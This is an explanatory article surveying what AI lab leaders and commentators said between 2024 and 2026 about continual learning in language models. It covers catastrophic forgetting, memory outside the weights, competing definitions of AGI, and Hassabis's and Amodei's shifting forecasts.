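# What frontier AI leaders have said about continual learning, 2024–2026

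## What continual learning is and how it became a public question

Continual learning is the ability to keep acquiring knowledge and skills from experience after training, without losing what was learned before. Some speakers call this ability "continuous learning" or "online learning". People learn this way throughout their working lives, but the large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini normally do not. Their developers train and release them, then leave them unchanged until a new version comes out.

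Researchers have worked on continual learning for decades, mostly in small networks. It became a public dispute between 2024 and 2026, when writers on AI and then the heads of the leading laboratories took positions on whether it is an obstacle to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term they define differently.

### Training, release and use

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a number called a weight, which starts out random. During training, a program feeds the network text, and the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The program then adjusts each weight slightly to make the token that actually follows more probable. Leading developers repeat this over tens of trillions of tokens. They then run further rounds of training, including reinforcement learning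 from human feedback, which adjusts the weights towards answers that people rate highly. All of this happens in large batches before release, as the news site Transformer explained in *Teaching AI to learn* (2026), and the developer freezes the weights at release.

Using the model involves only the first half of the procedure. The user's message goes into the context window, the text the model can take into account at one time, and the network computes a reply from that text and its fixed weights. No program measures the reply's error or adjusts the weights. Suppose a user corrects an assistant by telling it that the firm's financial year begins in April. For the rest of the conversation, the correction stays in the context window and the replies reflect it. A new conversation starts with an empty window and the same weights, so the correction is lost. A company may later add transcripts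 to the training data for a successor model, but that is a separate training run on the company's own schedule.

Developers freeze a model's weights for reasons besides convenience. Transformer pointed out that if every piece of feedback changed the weights, malicious users could easily teach a model to be racist, and even well-meaning users would probably wear away its original training.

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of what a model has already learned when it is trained on new material. A model with two weights, *a* and *b*, can show it. The model multiplies its first input by *a* and its second by *b*, then adds the results. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 1, it correctly answers 2 when both inputs are 1. Now suppose it is trained only on a new example, in which the first input is 1, the second is 0, and the correct answer is 3. Because the second input is 0, *b* doesn't affect the answer,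 so training changes only *a*, from 1 to 3. The model now gets the new example right but answers 4 to the old one. Training on both examples together would have found weights that fit both, *a* = 3 and *b* = −1.

The obvious remedy is to keep training on old data alongside the new, as developers of language models do when they update a model. This is not always practical. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) studied models at Bosch that had to learn 25 product configurations over five years without getting worse at the earlier ones. The machines produced too much sensor data to store it all and retrain repeatedly. Continual learning methods reduced cost-related indicators by more than 40 percent relative to the alternatives, including ordinary fine-tuning. However, this was a narrow prediction task, and a general-purpose language model has far more knowledge to retain.

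The brain seems to avoid this problem by dividing the work between two regions. The hippocampus stores new memories quickly, in patterns that overlap little, while the neocortex changes slowly, much as an artificial network does in training. Neuroscientists use the term consolidation for the process that turns recent experience into lasting knowledge, and they think part of it happens during sleep. Current language models have no obvious counterpart to the hippocampus, and several proposals for continual learning are attempts to build one.

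### Three ways to adapt

A model with frozen weights can still adapt by reading, which researchers call in-context learning. OpenAI's GPT-3 made this ability widely known in 2020. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, with a context window of over a million tokens, later learned a language that was not on the internet from a dictionary and grammar materials in its context. In *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, published in August 2025, Steve Newman, who writes the blog Second Thoughts, wondered whether examples in context only help a model recall ideas from its training. The Gemini result is evidence against the strongest version of that view, though a model that has read about thousands of grammars already has knowledge it can apply to a new one. What a model learns in context lasts only as long as the text stays in the window.

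Notes stored outside the model last longer. In retrieval-augmented generation, which researchers at Meta introduced in 2020, software searches an external database and copies relevant passages into the context window. Chatbot memory features also keep text outside the model and put some of it back when it seems useful. Transformer compared the result to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. Like his tattoos, the stored notes contain only what a person or program selected.

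The remaining route is to change the weights. Developers can fine-tune a whole model on new data, at the risk of it forgetting what it learned before. They can also train a small set of extra weights on top of the frozen ones, a technique called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Transformer likened a LoRA adapter to a sticky note in a cookbook, which can adjust a recipe but can't turn the book into a motorcycle manual. With both methods, a person usually decides what to train on and when, so neither yet amounts to a model that learns from its own work as it goes.

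Much of the public disagreement arises because the definition of continual learning does not specify which of these routes counts. People who say the problem is nearly solved may mean that a model with a long context and good notes will behave as though it had learned. That can be true even if no deployed model reliably changes its own weights, which may be what others mean when they call the problem unsolved.

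### The new hire and the saxophone student

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, wrote an early and influential description of the problem in his 165-page essay *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024. Its opening chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, argues that practical handicaps kept people from using all the ability models already had. One handicap it lists is that "they don't have long-term memory." Aschenbrenner compared GPT-4 to "a smart new hire that just showed up 5 minutes ago," who has not read the company's documents or message history, talked to the team, or learned the code. This person is not much use yet but would be quite useful after a month.

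Aschenbrenner called this the onboarding problem and thought it was tractable. Context windows had grown from about 2,000 tokens in GPT-3 to over a million in Gemini 1.5 Pro, so he suggested that a model could be given the month's reading all at once. He expected this, together with longer reasoning and the ability to operate a computer, to produce a "drop-in remote worker", and he considered AI on course for AGI by 2027. He acknowledged that this might fail, leaving the world with expert chatbots instead of expert coworkers. The research group Epoch AI later also described long context as a way to approach continual learning. In *The huge potential implications of long context inference*, it estimated that context lengths were growing about 30 times a year, and warned that very long contexts would be too slow or too expensive without progress in hardware and algorithms.

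Dwarkesh Patel, whose podcast has hosted many of the people in this dispute, disagreed with the assumption behind all this, that what a new hire gains in the first month is mostly information. His essay of 2 June 2025, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, did more than any other text to make continual learning widely debated.

Patel wrote that employees are useful less for their raw intelligence than for their ability to build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements as they practise. He claimed that language models cannot do this. Users, he said, get whatever abilities a model has out of the box and have no way to give it high-level feedback. He based this on more than a hundred hours spent building tools to tidy transcripts, find clips worth posting and help write essays. He rated the models five out of ten at these jobs, and they had not improved,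 whereas his human editors had become extremely good over time.

The argument also depends on a premise that is harder to establish, that no existing workaround makes up for the lack of continual learning. Patel argued that better instructions are not enough. He compared this approach to teaching the saxophone by letting a student make one attempt, sending her away at the first mistake, and handing written notes on what went wrong to the next student, who must then play Charlie Parker without any practice. However good the notes become, no student learns to play. He also argued that reinforcement learning on a particular job is not enough, because somebody has to build a practice environment for every small part of the work, and his editors needed no such environments. A model might one day build them for itself, but he thought that sounded very hard.

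In-context learning came closest to continual learning. Patel found that a model would begin to make good suggestions after he had rewritten several bad paragraphs, but it lost everything it had learned about his taste when the session ended. Summarising the session did not solve this. He reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, would often undo an optimisation he had worked out with it because the summary left out the reason for it. He expected summaries to be even less reliable outside software, where less of the work is text.

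Patel's last premise was that there is no obvious way to fit continuous learning into current kinds of models. He concluded from these premises that if AI progress stopped in June 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, had said on Patel's podcast that white-collar jobs should be automated within five years even if progress stalled. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would be able to learn a white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person.

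He was more optimistic about the longer run. He thought copies of a model that learned on the job could pool what they learned, so that one system would in effect be learning every job in the economy. That system might become a superintelligence without further advances in algorithms. He also expected plenty of warning, because competition would push the labs to release early, broken versions.

The saxophone example is apt but may overstate the problem. Playing the saxophone is a bodily skill that is very hard to teach in writing, while much office work consists of facts, preferences and procedures that people can write down. The example shows that notes fail for some kinds of learning, but it doesn't show how much of a given job requires them. Patel's evidence on that question was one person's use of mid-2025 models for podcast production.

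Two replies under the essay disputed specific premises. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued that reinforcement learning is not fundamentally different from how employees learn. Employees, he said, notice when something goes well or badly and adjust. Models are worse at judging their own work and need many more examples, but he saw these as differences of degree, and both were shrinking. He thought that simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably work for the podcast tasks, and that nobody had yet turned it into an easy product. He added that something other than learning limited models on most useful tasks at the time. In software, he said, they fell behind people given three hours because they were poor agents or got confused.

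Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, agreed with most of the essay but disagreed about the date. He gave flexible online learning a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. He argued that research would speed up once AI could do most programming, so an advance that seemed likely in 2032 would arrive years sooner. In his scenario, labs start by fine-tuning their models every week, then every day, on data from work in the field, and later find a more elegant method.

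Patel answered this line of thought in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He found it very implausible that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn would discover the algorithm for human-like learning. He also noted that labs were paying for custom training environments to teach models to use web browsers and spreadsheets. He argued that this spending would be pointless if models would soon learn such things by themselves, and that AGI was not close if they wouldn't. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a lab unsure of the answer would spend the money anyway, and Patel himself granted that it is efficient to teach common tools once. His stronger point was about less common skills. He described a dinner with a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, and an AI researcher who said that a model could easily be trained to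 do that. Patel argued that human workers are valuable because nobody has to build a training pipeline for how one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for the next small task.

By then he expected the problem to be solved gradually. He thought labs would probably release something in 2026 that they called continual learning, that it would count as progress, and that human-level performance might take another five to ten years. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had said in August 2025 that the problem might not be as difficult as it seems.

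### What the speakers mean by AGI

Whether AGI needs continual learning depends heavily on how AGI is defined. At Davos in January 2026, Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that AGI is "a system that can exhibit all the cognitive capabilities humans can" (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*). He stressed the word "all", saying the system would have to be able to produce a theory like general relativity or a new genre of art, and he added physical skill as a further requirement. In the same interview, he called learning "almost a defining feature" of AGI. Because people can keep learning, a system that cannot is more or less excluded by his definition.

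OpenAI's charter instead defines AGI by output, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." A system with frozen weights and excellent notes would qualify if it did most jobs better than people, which it could not do if most jobs require weeks of learning on the job. The charter dates from 2018, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). *Our principles*, a newer statement by the company's chief executive, Altman (2026), keeps the mission of making AGI benefit everyone but does not define AGI.

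Amodei dislikes the term "AGI" and prefers "powerful AI". In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), he described a model "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields". It could use a computer as a remote worker does, carry out tasks lasting hours, days or weeks on its own, and run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He summed this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter." In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he repeated the definition word for word and said he thought such a system could be as little as one to two years away. The definition doesn't require the model to learn after training. A task that lasts weeks may need something like it, but the definition leaves open how the model would manage such a task.

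The two writers who started the public argument each had their own standard for AGI. Aschenbrenner meant a system that could do all the work of an AI researcher or engineer. In December 2025, Patel suggested the complete automation of 95 percent of knowledge-work jobs. He defended changing his standard because models had passed the tests he would once have set, yet people still had those jobs. So when one speaker says AGI is two years away and another says ten, they may expect much the same machines but define AGI differently.

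### Four questions that run together

Even with a definition fixed, public remarks about continual learning tend to mix up four questions.

- Is it necessary for AGI?
- Is it necessary for AI to have very large economic effects?
- How hard is it to achieve?
- Would it be a good thing to have?

An answer to one of these questions settles little about the others. Patel's estimate of a quarter of white-collar jobs concerns economic effects, while his even bet on 2032 concerns difficulty. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who replied to him at length in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, has argued that models stuck near their present level without continual learning could still have "a transformational impact". This contradicts Patel on the economy but leaves open whether such models would be AGI.

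Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, called continual learning "the ultimate algorithmic nerd snipe", meaning a puzzle so attractive that it draws clever people away from more useful work. He expected further scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human learning without a special algorithm. He also said he would rather not see continual learning offered to the public, given the incentives of the companies that would run it. Transformer reported that the computer scientist Yejin Choi raised a different concern at Davos in January 2026, which was that a developer's pre-release safety tests may no longer hold if the model keeps changing after release.

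Much of the record consists of interviews. An interview shows what the speaker was willing to say that day, but it is weak evidence about unpublished research, which the speaker may know well and listeners cannot check. The speakers also have money at stake. Axios noted in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) that Aschenbrenner had founded an investment firm focused on AGI by the time his essay appeared. Amodei and Altman run companies that depend on investors' belief in rapid progress. Amodei has written that it is bad for the soul to spend too much time "talking your book", a trader's phrase for praising what one already owns.

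Caution about AGI can also be good for business. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that AGI should not become "a marketing term for commercial gain", and said that one or two big breakthroughs were probably still missing. He then described the depth of Google DeepMind's research talent as an advantage in finding them.

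## Google DeepMind's view that a breakthrough is still missing

Demis Hassabis led Google DeepMind until August 2026. From at least January 2025, he told interviewers that current models lacked several abilities AGI would need, usually including some form of memory or learning. His wording and his estimate of how soon AGI would arrive both changed over that time. Several senior colleagues agreed that models should learn from experience, but had other ideas about where a model should keep what it learns.

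### From "long-term memory" to "continual learning"

In a January 2025 interview, Hassabis said models were missing "things like reasoning, hierarchical planning, long-term memory." Hierarchical planning means breaking a goal into steps, and those steps into smaller ones. He added that models were strong at some things and surprisingly weak at others, and that they could not invent scientific hypotheses. He asked whether a system that could play Go at champion level could also have invented the game. He still thought AGI was "probably three to five years away."

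*Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what’s still needed for AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces this passage and notes a change in vocabulary. Hassabis had sometimes seemed to use "long-term memory" to mean continual learning, before speaking explicitly of continual learning on Google DeepMind's podcast around the end of 2025.

The newer term can imply a harder target, because a chatbot can have a kind of long-term memory, such as a database of old conversations, without any change to its weights. In a January 2026 interview at Davos, published in full in Kantrowitz's *Inside Google DeepMind’s AI Strategy*, Hassabis described Personal Intelligence, a Google feature released the week before, as "the first baby steps". He wanted more than having the user's data in the context window. Ideally, he said, there would be something deeper that "actually changes the model over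 time", and "that technique has not been cracked yet."

He still listed memory separately at Davos, where he described the breakthroughs he had in mind as "along the lines of things like continual learning, better memory, longer context windows". He immediately corrected "longer" to more efficient context windows, which would keep only the important things. He also asked for better long-term reasoning and planning. A year earlier his list had begun with just "reasoning", and he may have narrowed this to long-term reasoning because models had become much better at shorter problems.

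He was not certain that AGI needs a breakthrough. He told Kantrowitz that it remained to be seen whether scaling up existing ideas would be enough. "If you were to push me", he said, he would side with those who expect to need one or two big innovations. He was sure that large foundation models would be a key component of AGI, and his only doubt was whether they would be the sole component. He rejected the view of Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, that they are a dead end.

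At the AI summit in New Delhi in February, Hassabis named continual learning, long-term planning and consistency as three gaps. By inconsistency he meant that a model can win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad and still get elementary maths wrong if someone phrases the question a certain way. Business Chief's *DeepMind CEO* quotes him as wanting systems to "continually learn online from experience, to learn from the context they're in". This is a looser requirement than the one he gave at Davos, because a model with frozen weights already learns from its context to some extent.

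Hassabis gave a similar list in an interview with the start-up accelerator Y Combinator dated 2 May 2026. According to Chinese notes on the interview, *Demis Hassabis AGI 框架与判断* (2026), the unsolved problems were continual learning, long-horizon reasoning and memory. He was almost certain that the final system would include today's pre-training, reinforcement learning from human feedback and chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. But he gave only even odds that AGI would need one or two further breakthroughs, whereas in January he had leaned towards thinking it would. If the notes are accurate, he had become slightly more open to the idea that existing methods would be enough.

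### The case for consolidation

Hassabis wrote his doctoral thesis on the hippocampus, and his main argument against relying on longer context draws on that work. It starts from his claim, reported in the notes on the Y Combinator interview, that a million tokens cover only about 20 minutes of live video. At that rate, an assistant would take in 24 million tokens watching an eight-hour working day and 480 million over a month of twenty working days. Aschenbrenner's suggestion that a model could absorb a new hire's first month in one reading works only if that month consists mostly of text.

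In an interview published in Chinese on 13 June 2026 as 图灵人工智能's *让AI像爱因斯坦？*, Hassabis called it wasteful to put everything into a long context window, since very little of it is worth keeping. The real problem, he said, was how to extract the useful information and integrate it into what the system already knows without overwriting that knowledge.

Integration in this sense means more than storing information. An employee who learns in March that a supplier is unreliable will be more sceptical of that supplier's promises in June, without looking anything up. A stored note has the same effect only if the software retrieves it at the right moment, and it may not link a new promise to an old delay.

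Up to this point, Hassabis is making a fairly strong engineering argument. He also draws an analogy to the brain. In the June interview, he pointed out that the brain replays the day's events during sleep, and he thought AI might need a similar process. The brain shows that selective consolidation is possible and that at least one general intelligence uses it, but it doesn't show that a machine must use it too. A computer may be able to reach the same result another way, because it can keep an exact copy of everything it has read and search it quickly, which no brain can do.

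The analogy has led to useful engineering before. DeepMind's deep Q-network, or DQN, learned to play Atari video games with a technique called experience replay, which Hassabis traces to replay in the brain. The program stored past moves and their results, then trained the network on random samples of them rather than in the order they happened. This kept the most recent play from dominating the training. However, because the sampling was random, DQN lacked the selectivity that Hassabis now emphasises. It also had to keep the raw experience, which was impractical at Bosch. Google researchers have since proposed architectures with memory that updates during use, including Titans and Nested Learning, but Hassabis still described the problem as open in mid-2026.

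At Davos he also cited as precedents AlphaZero, which learned board games from scratch by playing against itself, and AlphaGo Zero, which he said "also learned on top of the knowledge it already had." The question was whether Google DeepMind could combine such methods with large foundation models so that the models would learn "out in the wild." He conceded that games are much easier than the real world.

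That concession matters because a game's rules settle who has won and a program can play itself millions of times, so it has reliable feedback and almost unlimited practice, while an office assistant has neither. In May 2026, Oriol Vinyals, then a vice president of research at Google DeepMind and a co-lead of the Gemini models, argued that a shortage of data limits language models in a way it never limited game-playing systems. He was speaking on Unsupervised Learning's *Gemini Co-Lead on World Models, RL's Next Domains & Continual Learning*, a podcast recorded the day after Google's I/O conference. AlphaZero also learned in a training run before its matches, and its weights stayed fixed during a match, as a chatbot's do during a conversation.

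The argument from quantity shows that something has to select what a model keeps, but not whether the selected material should be stored in the weights or in well-organised files.

### Memory outside the weights

Vinyals argued on the podcast that a memory resembling a file system is more practical than putting memories into the weights when a company has to serve a model at scale. He and Hassabis both drew on their backgrounds in neuroscience, but knowing how the brain consolidates memories did not lead them to the same design. Vinyals also thought that AGI might already be here in some meaningful sense.

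A server can answer many people at once because they all share the same weights. If each user had personal weights, the server would have to fetch the right set for every request. Pichai and Hassabis, in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, put the Gemini app's monthly users at more than 950 million in August 2026. If each had 100 megabytes of personal weights, Google would need 95 petabytes to store them all. Storing 100 kilobytes of written notes for each user would take 95 terabytes, a thousandth of the space. This comparison concerns storage and serving, and does not show whether notes can teach a model as much as training does.

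Koray Kavukcuoglu, then the laboratory's chief technology officer and soon to be its head, discussed the subject with Vinyals, Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer during I/O in May. Logan Kilpatrick of Google DeepMind hosted the conversation, and the edited transcript is titled *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*. When asked what the company might announce a year later, Kavukcuoglu said, "Something that might be happening in a year's time is self-learning."

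Kilpatrick asked whether this was the same as continual learning. Kavukcuoglu said the two were related and that for some people they might be the same. But he then described AI agents that write code, take on more of the research and eventually improve parts of Gemini. That ability differs from continual learning because a model can help build a better successor without learning anything from the work itself.

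Other remarks in the conversation address what is missing more directly, but the transcript is unreliable about who made them. It attributes the same joke about having twins to Vinyals in one place and to Shazeer in another. A speaker labelled Kavukcuoglu admits that "I personally felt like we would have made more progress on continual learning", and is disappointed that models had not developed a more organic structure. This speaker may well have been Dean. A few minutes later, someone says Dean had always wanted to build a system "with more plasticity and fluidity", and adds that the group had not disagreed with that goal, but the current design had kept doing better in experiments.

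In another remark attributed to Kavukcuoglu, the speaker hoped that a model could improve through experience "without necessarily needing to update its weights", by adding to some sort of knowledge base. The speaker said early versions existed but were not yet good enough for everyone to want to turn them on. Kilpatrick gave the example of a model that is asked about one thing and brings in an unrelated personal detail, such as a friend's birthday party. If Kavukcuoglu did say this, he would accept a weaker form of continual learning than Hassabis, who wanted the model itself to change.

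Shazeer, another Gemini co-lead, pointed to a different weakness. He said people learn about a thousand times more efficiently than language models. A person might hear a billion words in a lifetime, while a model trains on trillions. A colleague objected that evolution has in effect pre-trained people, and Shazeer replied that the "source code", presumably the genome, is quite small. A month at work supplies few examples of any one task, so a model that needs a thousand times as much data would learn slowly on the job even if it could change its weights freely.

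### Whether researchers studied the wrong problems

Andrew Lampinen, who has published research from Google DeepMind on learning in people and neural networks, argued in *What are the real problems of continual learning?* (2026) that the field had focused on what turned out to be the wrong problems. The post, dated 29 May, doesn't name an employer, so it is evidence of one researcher's opinion, not the laboratory's.

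Continual learning researchers originally worried about catastrophic forgetting, which they usually studied by training small networks, sometimes only a few layers deep, on many tasks in turn. Lampinen thinks scale has greatly reduced the problem. Developers already train large language models in stages on very different material, which would not work if each stage erased what the model had learned in the previous one.

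Simple algebra shows why size might help. An answer's gradient lists its sensitivity to each weight. When a training step changes the answer to a new example, it also shifts the answer to an old one, roughly in proportion to the dot product of their gradients. In the two-weight model from the previous section, the old example has the gradient (1, 1) and the new one (1, 0). Their dot product is 1 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 1, so raising the new answer by 2 also raised the old answer by 2. If the new example had depended only on a third weight, the gradients would have been (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), with a dot product of 0, and the model would have forgotten nothing.

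Wider networks have more room to keep tasks apart in this way, and Lampinen cites findings that their gradients do overlap less. Pre-trained models also forget less than models trained from scratch, and this advantage grows with model size. Even when performance on an old task collapses, the network often retains the knowledge, and retraining only the final layers can recover it.

Lampinen takes a similar view of loss of plasticity, a network's declining ability to learn after long training. Common techniques such as weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, reduce it substantially. Some researchers also blame the artificially sharp boundaries between tasks in the experiments, and think networks would stay plastic if their surroundings changed gradually.

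Language models are still weak at cumulative learning. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts will learn the next one faster, and may come to understand the earlier ones better. Language models have trained on huge numbers of tasks, but they don't reliably get these benefits when they enter an entirely new field. They can often learn a new task in context, but nobody has a universal method for retaining that knowledge outside the context.

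Hassabis wants a system to integrate new knowledge with what it already knows without overwriting the old. If Lampinen is right, large models already avoid much of the overwriting, and integration is the harder part.

Lampinen also acknowledges that the pieces of a solution may already exist. A model could write notes, draw further inferences from them, retrieve them when useful and later train on them. The obstacle may simply be the cost of updating weights often, or differently for each user. Vinyals raised much the same objection, but Lampinen expects it to weaken as ever smaller models reach a given level of performance.

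Alternatively, something more fundamental may have to change. Language models sharply separate what they learn in context from what training puts into the weights. Brains also have several learning systems, but these overlap in time. Changes in the connections between neurons can last anywhere from milliseconds to a lifetime, and episodic memory can operate within a minute. If this overlap matters, moving each day's experience into the weights overnight would copy only part of what the brain does. Hassabis's comparison with sleep may therefore suggest too simple a design.

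Lampinen also doubts that continual learning is necessary for any particular goal. A mathematician may learn a new field more efficiently than a language model does, but models have still produced new insights.

### New leadership and a shorter forecast

On 5 August 2026 Google announced that Hassabis would stop running Google DeepMind day to day and become its chair and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Kavukcuoglu took over as senior vice president of Google DeepMind, responsible for both Gemini and frontier research. Dean left to start a public benefit corporation with Sanjay Ghemawat, another long-serving Google engineer. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported the changes alongside model delays and the loss of several top researchers, including a Gemini co-lead, to competitors.

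In his message to staff, Hassabis wrote that AGI felt "close at hand". Neither he nor Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, mentioned continual learning in the announcement.

In October, Hassabis told *The Wall Street Journal* that AGI was two to three years away. Many reports presented this as the latest in a series of steadily shorter forecasts. For instance, 程 (2026) wrote in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* that before 2026, Hassabis had long forecast five to ten years. The January 2025 interview doesn't fit that account. The table converts each forecast into approximate calendar years.

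| Date | Occasion | Time until AGI | Implied arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Interview | Three to five years | 2028–2030 |
| January 2026 | Davos | Five to ten years | 2031–2036 |
| April 2026 | Interview | Very likely within five years | By 2031 |
| June 2026 | Stanford | Three to five years, give or take one | 2029–2031 |
| October 2026 | *The Wall Street Journal* | Two to three years | 2028–2029 |

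The April and June figures come from 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). The June forecast was part of a conversation with Stanford's president, Jonathan Levin, which McDowell (2026) wrote up for the university.

The October forecast falls in almost the same calendar years as the one from January 2025, though the estimate moved several years later in between. Different definitions may explain part of the movement. At Davos, Hassabis explicitly included physical skill and said that robotics was still a long way off, while the October reports describe a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities.

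It isn't clear whether he still counted continual learning among the missing pieces in October. 澎湃新闻's account doesn't mention it. InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»* (2026) reports that he expected AGI to differ from current models in its ability to think consistently and propose original ideas. 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026) adds that Google DeepMind still had several technical limits to overcome.

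His preferred test of originality would not settle the matter either. In New Delhi he proposed training a model on knowledge up to about 1911 and seeing whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Another version uses a 1901 cutoff and checks whether the model could produce Einstein's work of 1905. A model with frozen weights could in principle pass either version if it could sustain a long enough line of reasoning in one session.

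The Effective Altruism Forum post raises a more general objection to such forecasts. The abilities Hassabis considers missing are old research problems. Papers on hierarchical reinforcement learning, for example, go back to the early 1990s. The post suggests that people should forecast each ability separately, and that most would then probably expect AGI later. If AGI requires four missing abilities, each with an independent 70 percent chance of arriving by 2029, the chance of having them all by then is 0.7⁴, or about 24 percent. They probably aren't independent, since a good method of consolidation might also improve long-term planning, so the chance would be between 24 and 70 percent.

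The age of a problem is weaker evidence, because researchers worked on catastrophic forgetting for decades and then, on Lampinen's account, much of the improvement came from making networks larger for other reasons. Hassabis may also have shortened his forecast because he had come to think it more likely that existing methods are enough, as his even odds in May suggest. In April he had named computing power as the biggest bottleneck. According to 澎湃新闻, he based the October forecast partly on progress at Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company he runs. That progress has little bearing on whether a model can learn after its release.

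## Anthropic's view that it may be unnecessary and is probably soon solved

Dario Amodei has said that, even without continual learning, AI can transform the economy and may even become what he calls a country of geniuses in a data center. He has also said that researchers will probably solve continual learning soon anyway. He made both claims in a single answer in July 2025 and defended them at length when Patel interviewed him in February 2026. At about that time, Hassabis was leaning towards the view that AGI needed another breakthrough, while Amodei thought existing methods might be enough.

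### The remark of July 2025

People usually quote one phrase from the earlier interview, Amodei's remark that continual learning may be "not as difficult as it seems". Transformer dated the remark to August 2025, but Amodei made it on an episode of Kantrowitz's *Big Technology Podcast* that premiered on 30 July (transcribed in The Singju Post, 2025). Kantrowitz had read out Patel's complaint about the lack of continual learning and suggested that this lack was a glaring liability.

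Amodei first explained why continual learning might not matter. He imagined a Nobel Prize-winning biologist who could no longer absorb new information. One such person would be badly handicapped, he said, but ten million of them would still make a lot of breakthroughs. He concluded that language models could affect the whole economy "even if we never solved continual learning and memory".

One problem with the thought experiment is that ten million biologists who can't absorb anything new can't build on one another's discoveries. Amodei partly addressed this with his next point. He said that models do learn within the context window, and that nothing in principle prevents a window of 100 million words, which he described as roughly what a person hears in a lifetime. That is probably too low for a lifetime, since over 70 years it comes to about 3,900 words a day, or less than half an hour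 of speech. Still, a window of that size would hold a great deal of recent biology. Amodei thought longer contexts would fill many of the gaps but not all of them.

He then turned to methods that change the weights, mentioning an old idea from reinforcement learning in which an inner loop learns during one episode and an outer loop learns across many. Suppose an episode consists of editing ten videos for the same client, each marked out of ten. A model that ignores the client's comments might score 5 every time, for a total of 50. One that uses them might score 5, 6, 7 and 8, then 9 on each of the remaining six, for a total of 80. If training rewards the total, the outer loop adjusts the weights to favour whatever made the second model improve. The model therefore practises learning from a client, and can keep doing so in context after its developer freezes the weights. If the outer loop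 kept running after release, the model would also retain what it learned from each client. Amodei did not say which version he meant.

He was optimistic because of what had happened with reasoning, which he said had looked like a fundamental obstacle two years earlier but turned out to need only reinforcement learning and room for the model to write down intermediate steps. He said there was already "maybe some evidence", which he did not describe, that continual learning would also "fall to scale, plus a slightly different way of thinking about things".

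The precedent is encouraging but not very similar, because a program can check results in mathematics and games but can rarely check whether work meets a manager's preferences. Amodei acknowledged the general difficulty in the February interview, where he was more confident about tasks with checkable results than about writing a novel or planning a mission to Mars. He said, though, that training on checkable tasks already improved performance on the others.

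### From broad training to a country of geniuses

The fullest version of the argument is in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei starts from "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", a 2017 document in which he argued that clever techniques matter much less than a few basic inputs. These include computing power, the quantity and breadth of data, the length of training, and an objective that keeps working as the other inputs grow.

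Breadth of training matters most here. Amodei recalled that GPT-1, an early OpenAI model trained on a narrow collection of fiction, did not generalise well to other kinds of text. GPT-2 was trained on a wide range of web pages and did much better. Given a list of house sizes and prices, it would continue the pattern, in effect performing a crude linear regression it had not been taught. Amodei believes reinforcement learning is developing in the same way. The labs began with mathematics competitions, moved on to code, and are now adding many other tasks. He expects models to generalise from these to tasks they have not been trained on.

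Amodei gave the same answer to Patel's argument that labs would not pay for so many custom training environments if models were about to learn by themselves. Speaking only for Anthropic, he said the company wanted enough variety for the model to generalise and was not trying to teach every skill separately, just as earlier developers had not collected web pages to teach each page. If he is right, a laboratory would not need a new training pipeline for its own way of preparing slides, because a broadly trained model would pick it up from instructions and a few examples.

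Patel pressed him on why models need far more data than people to learn. Amodei agreed that this was a puzzle but guessed that it didn't matter. He said a model starts with random weights, while evolution gives the human brain a lot of structure before birth. He therefore placed pre-training between evolution and what a person learns in life, and in-context learning between a person's long-term and short-term learning. Shazeer's point about the small size of the genome applies here too.

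Amodei said that some human ways of learning have no exact counterpart in a language model. On his scale, long-term learning of the kind Patel's editors do over several months falls between pre-training and in-context learning. The disagreement is over whether those two methods cover most of the space between them, as Amodei's argument requires.

He thought they might. Training gives a model far wider knowledge than any employee has. He said that a pre-trained model knew more than he did about samurai, baseball and electronic filters, and that this alone might make models better at everything. He also described in-context learning as like human learning on the job, but "a little weaker and a little short term". He said a million tokens could amount to days of human learning and would take him days or weeks to read.

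A rough calculation supports that estimate but also shows its limits. A million tokens of English is about 750,000 words and takes about 52 hours to read at 240 words a minute. Six months of full-time work is about 1,040 hours, so an employee who did nothing but read would read about 20 million tokens. At the rate Hassabis gave for live video, the same 1,040 hours would be more than three billion tokens.

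Amodei concluded that broad training and in-context learning "may just be enough" to produce a country of geniuses. He added that he didn't know for sure and that gaps might remain. He was more confident that existing methods would generate trillions of dollars in revenue.

He then turned to continual learning itself, which he defined as a single model learning on the job. He said Anthropic was working on it and that there was "a good chance that in the next year or two, we also solve that". He declined to go through all the ideas but named one, making the context longer.

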